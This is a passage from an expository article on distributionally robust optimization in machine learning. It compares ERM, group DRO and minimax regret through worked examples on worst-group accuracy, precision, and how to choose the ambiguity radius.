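Last-layer retraining may reduce average accuracy less. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that it generally keeps average accuracy close to ERM's on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. But Kirichenko and colleagues' version lost about 4 points on Waterbirds and CelebA and 5 on CivilComments, so the loss seems to depend on how the retraining is done.

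Whether average accuracy falls also depends on how the average weights each group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) uses test data with equal numbers from each group, and finds that average accuracy tends to rise along with worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy falls when each group is weighted by its share of the training data.

### When there is nothing to pay

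Average and worst-group accuracy trade off only when doing better on one group means doing worse on another. If one available model is best for every group, ERM and group DRO can both produce it, and robustness doesn't reduce average accuracy.

Duchi and Namkoong give a condition under which the same parameters minimize both the average loss and the worst-case loss over any f-divergence ball. The condition is that, for every threshold $t$, those parameters give the lowest probability of a loss above $t$. Linear regression meets this condition if the true relationship is linear and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Even then, the DRO estimate can be less precise when data are limited.

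An example with bird photographs shows where an unavoidable loss of average accuracy comes from. Suppose two kinds of bird are equally common, the background matches the bird in 95% of photographs, and 5% of the birds are too blurry to recognize. The model with the highest average accuracy guesses the blurry birds from the background. It is right on every matching photograph and on 95% of the mismatched ones, for an average of 99.75%. The model with the highest worst-group accuracy guesses the blurry birds at random and is right on 97.5% of both matching and mismatched photographs. It loses 2.25 points on average and gains 2.5 on the worst group, or 0.9 points lost for each point gained.

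The loss in average accuracy on the real Waterbirds dataset was only 0.13. This suggests that most of ERM's errors were on birds the network could have recognized, which fits the good results Kirichenko and colleagues got with plain gray backgrounds.

Among Hu and colleagues' datasets, Phishing comes closest to showing a worst-case improvement with no increase in ordinary error. The structured method lowered the worst-case error by 1.1 points and left the ordinary error practically unchanged.

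### Preparing for shifts that won't happen

An ambiguity set that is too large makes a model pay for protection it doesn't need, as described earlier for f-divergence balls.

Group DRO can have the same problem. In the hypothetical example from the beginning, model A errs on 5% of the majority and 45% of the minority, and model B errs on 11% and 15%. Suppose the minority's share is 10% now and will never exceed 12%. Model A then has the lower error rate on every distribution that can occur. Even at a 12% share, its error rate is 9.8%, compared with 11.5% for model B. Group DRO still selects B, because the set of distributions it optimizes over includes a population made up entirely of the minority.

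Adding groups makes the set of possible worst cases larger and worst-group accuracy noisier. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on every group and each group has 50 test examples. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% with four groups and about 66% with 64 groups, purely by chance. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that a single very hard group can also pull the minimum down, and that such a group is more likely when there are many groups. It proposes averaging accuracy over the three worst groups instead. In its tests of group subsampling with many groups, choosing models by this average almost always gave fairer results.

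### A group that can't improve

Suppose no model can get below 30% error on one group, perhaps because its labels are unreliable, while another group could reach 2%. A model with errors of 30% and 2% has the same worst-case error, 30%, as a model with errors of 30% and 29%, so reducing the second group's error below 30% does not improve the worst-case objective.

As in the earlier example of two hospitals, worst-case training can select a model that is clearly worse for the group with reliable data. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with squared error. In one distribution the value is always 0.1, and in the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 for both. Worst-case training selects 0.6, which is much further from 0.1, because it gives a slightly lower error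 on the noisy distribution.

| Prediction | Loss, constant value | Loss, coin flip | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

DRO predicts 0.6 because this lowers the loss on the coin flip by 0.03, even though it raises the loss on the constant value by 0.21. Most of the coin flip's loss is noise, since even the ideal prediction for it, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25.

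Agarwal and Zhang propose minimizing the largest regret instead. Regret is another name for the excess loss described earlier, a model's loss minus the lowest attainable one:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\Bigl[L_Q(\theta)-\inf_{\theta'}L_Q(\theta')\Bigr].$$

This minimax regret objective gives 0.3. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) uses regret for the same reason. With squared error, the loss at each site includes the variance of the noise there, so minimizing the largest loss can overfit to a few noisy sites.

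With $n$ examples and a limit of $B$ on how much the adversary can increase any example's weight, Agarwal and Zhang show that the learned model's regret on every distribution in the set is close to the best possible, with an error proportional to $B/\sqrt n$. For squared error and a convex class of models, the error can shrink as fast as $B/n$. DRO doesn't always get this faster rate, even for the worst-case loss it minimizes.

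But regret can also give a bad answer. Agarwal and Zhang describe three models with roughly these losses:

| Model | Loss on distribution 1 | Loss on distribution 2 | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret picks model 2, which is 0.01 better than model 3 on the first distribution and 0.50 worse on the second. DRO picks model 3, which is arguably the right choice. Minimax regret is misled by model 1, which does terribly on the second distribution but is perfect on the first, and so sets a standard there that no acceptable compromise can meet.

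Minimax regret also has practical limits. The theory assumes a finite list of distributions, and the algorithm may need around $n^2$ rounds of training on reweighted data. The best attainable loss is also hard to estimate for a small group. If a large network can fit every training example, the lowest training loss is close to zero for every group, and minimax regret reduces to DRO. A trainer would need regularized models or held-out data to estimate how much of a group's loss is unavoidable.

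### The cost in false alarms

Average accuracy can also hide false positives. Yang and colleagues found a trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision, which they call alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis.

Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a class the model recognizes within each group. If the worst group has a rare label, one way to raise its accuracy is to predict that label more often, which usually produces more false alarms. How much this hurts precision depends on the label's frequency $\pi$. If a model recognizes a fraction $s$ of the cases and raises a false alarm on a fraction $f$ of everyone else, then

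$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

A model that correctly classifies 75% of ill patients and 75% of healthy ones has a worst-class accuracy of 75%, however common the illness is. But the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 75% when half the patients are ill to 25% when 10% are ill and 3% when 1% are.

A hospital might accept many false alarms if the next step is a cheap second test, but not if it is surgery. But if "healthy" is the rare label, as it could be in a ward where most X-rays show disease, low precision for that label means that many of the patients the model clears are ill.

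A hospital can adjust a robust model to how common the disease is among its patients by moving the decision threshold, which trades false alarms against missed cases and requires no retraining. But it should check precision in each group as well as accuracy.

### Choosing the radius

Unlike group DRO, a method with a limited radius can compromise between average and worst-group performance.

Hu and colleagues' structured objective adds $\sqrt\delta$ times the standard deviation of the error across groups to the average error. For models A and B, the scores are

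$$A:\;9+12\sqrt\delta,\qquad B:\;11.4+1.2\sqrt\delta .$$

A has the lower score until $\delta$ reaches about 0.05, after which B does. At that radius, the adversary can raise the minority's share from 10% to one sixth, where the two models are equally accurate. Choosing a radius therefore means deciding how large a shift to prepare for.

Hu and colleagues suggest estimating both terms by cross-validation and increasing $\delta$ until the loss in ordinary accuracy is as large as the trainer will accept. This shows how much ordinary accuracy falls at each radius, but not which shift will occur.

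Duchi and Namkoong consider the right choice an open question and offer two rules of thumb. One is to tune on a small sample from a group that is harder than average, which worked well in the simulation described earlier. The other needs no extra data:

1. Sort the training examples by the value to predict and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Hold out 20% of each group and train on the rest with several radii and divergences.
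3. Keep the model whose loss on its worst held-out group is lowest.

In a simulation with a 10% minority, the second rule improved the minority's results while worsening the average very little. With a continuous range of groups, the rule was somewhat too conservative.

A larger set can also require more data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that with a chi-square ball of fixed radius, the error in estimating the worst-case loss shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If the divergence grows more slowly, like $t^{1.5}$ instead of $t^2$, the adversary can put more weight on rare examples. The error then shrinks only as $1/n^{1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many. No method can fundamentally improve on these rates in the worst case.

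### What happens on the actual test distribution

Most DRO theory concerns either the training distribution or the worst distribution in the set. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) proves a bound for one particular shifted distribution, the target. The bound applies to Wasserstein sets and assumes a bounded loss that changes by at most $L$ when the data move by one unit.

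Let $d$ be the distance between the training and target distributions, and let $r$ be the radius. The bounds limit the excess loss, meaning the model's loss on the target minus the lowest possible loss there. Apart from sampling error and a term that both methods share, they are

$$\text{ERM: } L\,d,\qquad \text{DRO: } L\,\max(d-r,\,0)+\Lambda_r .$$

The first DRO term covers the part of the shift that lies outside the ball, and it falls to zero when the ball reaches the target. The second, $\Lambda_r$, accounts for the loss that caution can add. It is the largest increase in loss that a shift of size $r$ could cause for the decision that is best on the training distribution, and it grows with the radius.

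When the radius is no larger than the shift, the DRO expression is never higher than the ERM expression, because $\Lambda_r$ can't exceed $L\,r$. It is lower only if the loss rises more slowly than the limit $L$ allows. In the paper's example, the loss rises at exactly that limit. With a radius of 0.5 and a shift of 0.8, both expressions equal 0.8. If the shift is 0.2 instead, the ERM expression is 0.2 and the DRO expression is 0.5. For any radius below 1, both methods make the same decision, so their true losses are identical.

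The theorem explains how too large a radius can hurt, but it doesn't prove that DRO beats ERM on the target. Both expressions are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The result also doesn't cover group DRO or f-divergence balls.

If the size of the shift is known, Li and colleagues recommend setting the radius equal to it. They tried this in a simulation of a shop that stocks two products, one of which is more expensive to run out of. DRO ordered more of that product. This saved money when demand for it rose but could cost money when demand rose mainly for the other product. (With an unrestricted Wasserstein ball, DRO is the same as ERM for this problem, so they let only the average demand shift.)

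Overestimating the shift can be expensive. In a second simulation, ten stores could order stock early or pay more for emergency orders. When early orders were cheap and the assumed shift was too large, DRO cost substantially more than ERM. Buying more stock brought almost no benefit because there was already enough to avoid nearly all the emergency costs.

### Who bears the cost

Duchi and Namkoong defend the loss of average accuracy for uses such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, criminal justice and credit, where failures on unusual cases do serious harm. Average accuracy counts every error equally, so a model that avoids many small mistakes can score higher than one that avoids a few disasters.

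Per 10,000 CelebA photographs with the original mix of groups, group DRO makes about 35 fewer errors on blond men than ERM and about 235 more on everyone else. Without any shift, group DRO is therefore the better choice only if an error on a blond man matters at least about seven times as much as any other error. That ratio would be unreasonable for hair color, but it might be too low for a group of patients whose disease is fatal if a doctor misses it.

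One objection is that worst-case training can make groups more equal by making some of them worse off. This happened to the large groups when Sagawa and colleagues adjusted too strongly for group size. This may be worthwhile when it helps the worst group, but it is harder to defend in the noisy-group example, where the second group's error could rise from 2% to 29% without helping anyone.

Raising one group's loss can never lower the worst-case objective, because every distribution in the set gives each group a weight of zero or more. By contrast, a model trained to minimize the accuracy gap between groups can do so just by getting worse on the better-served group. But the worst-case objective may not penalize a higher loss on one group. Adding a small multiple of the average loss would fix this, because a model with errors of 30% and 2% would then score better than one with 30% and 29%.
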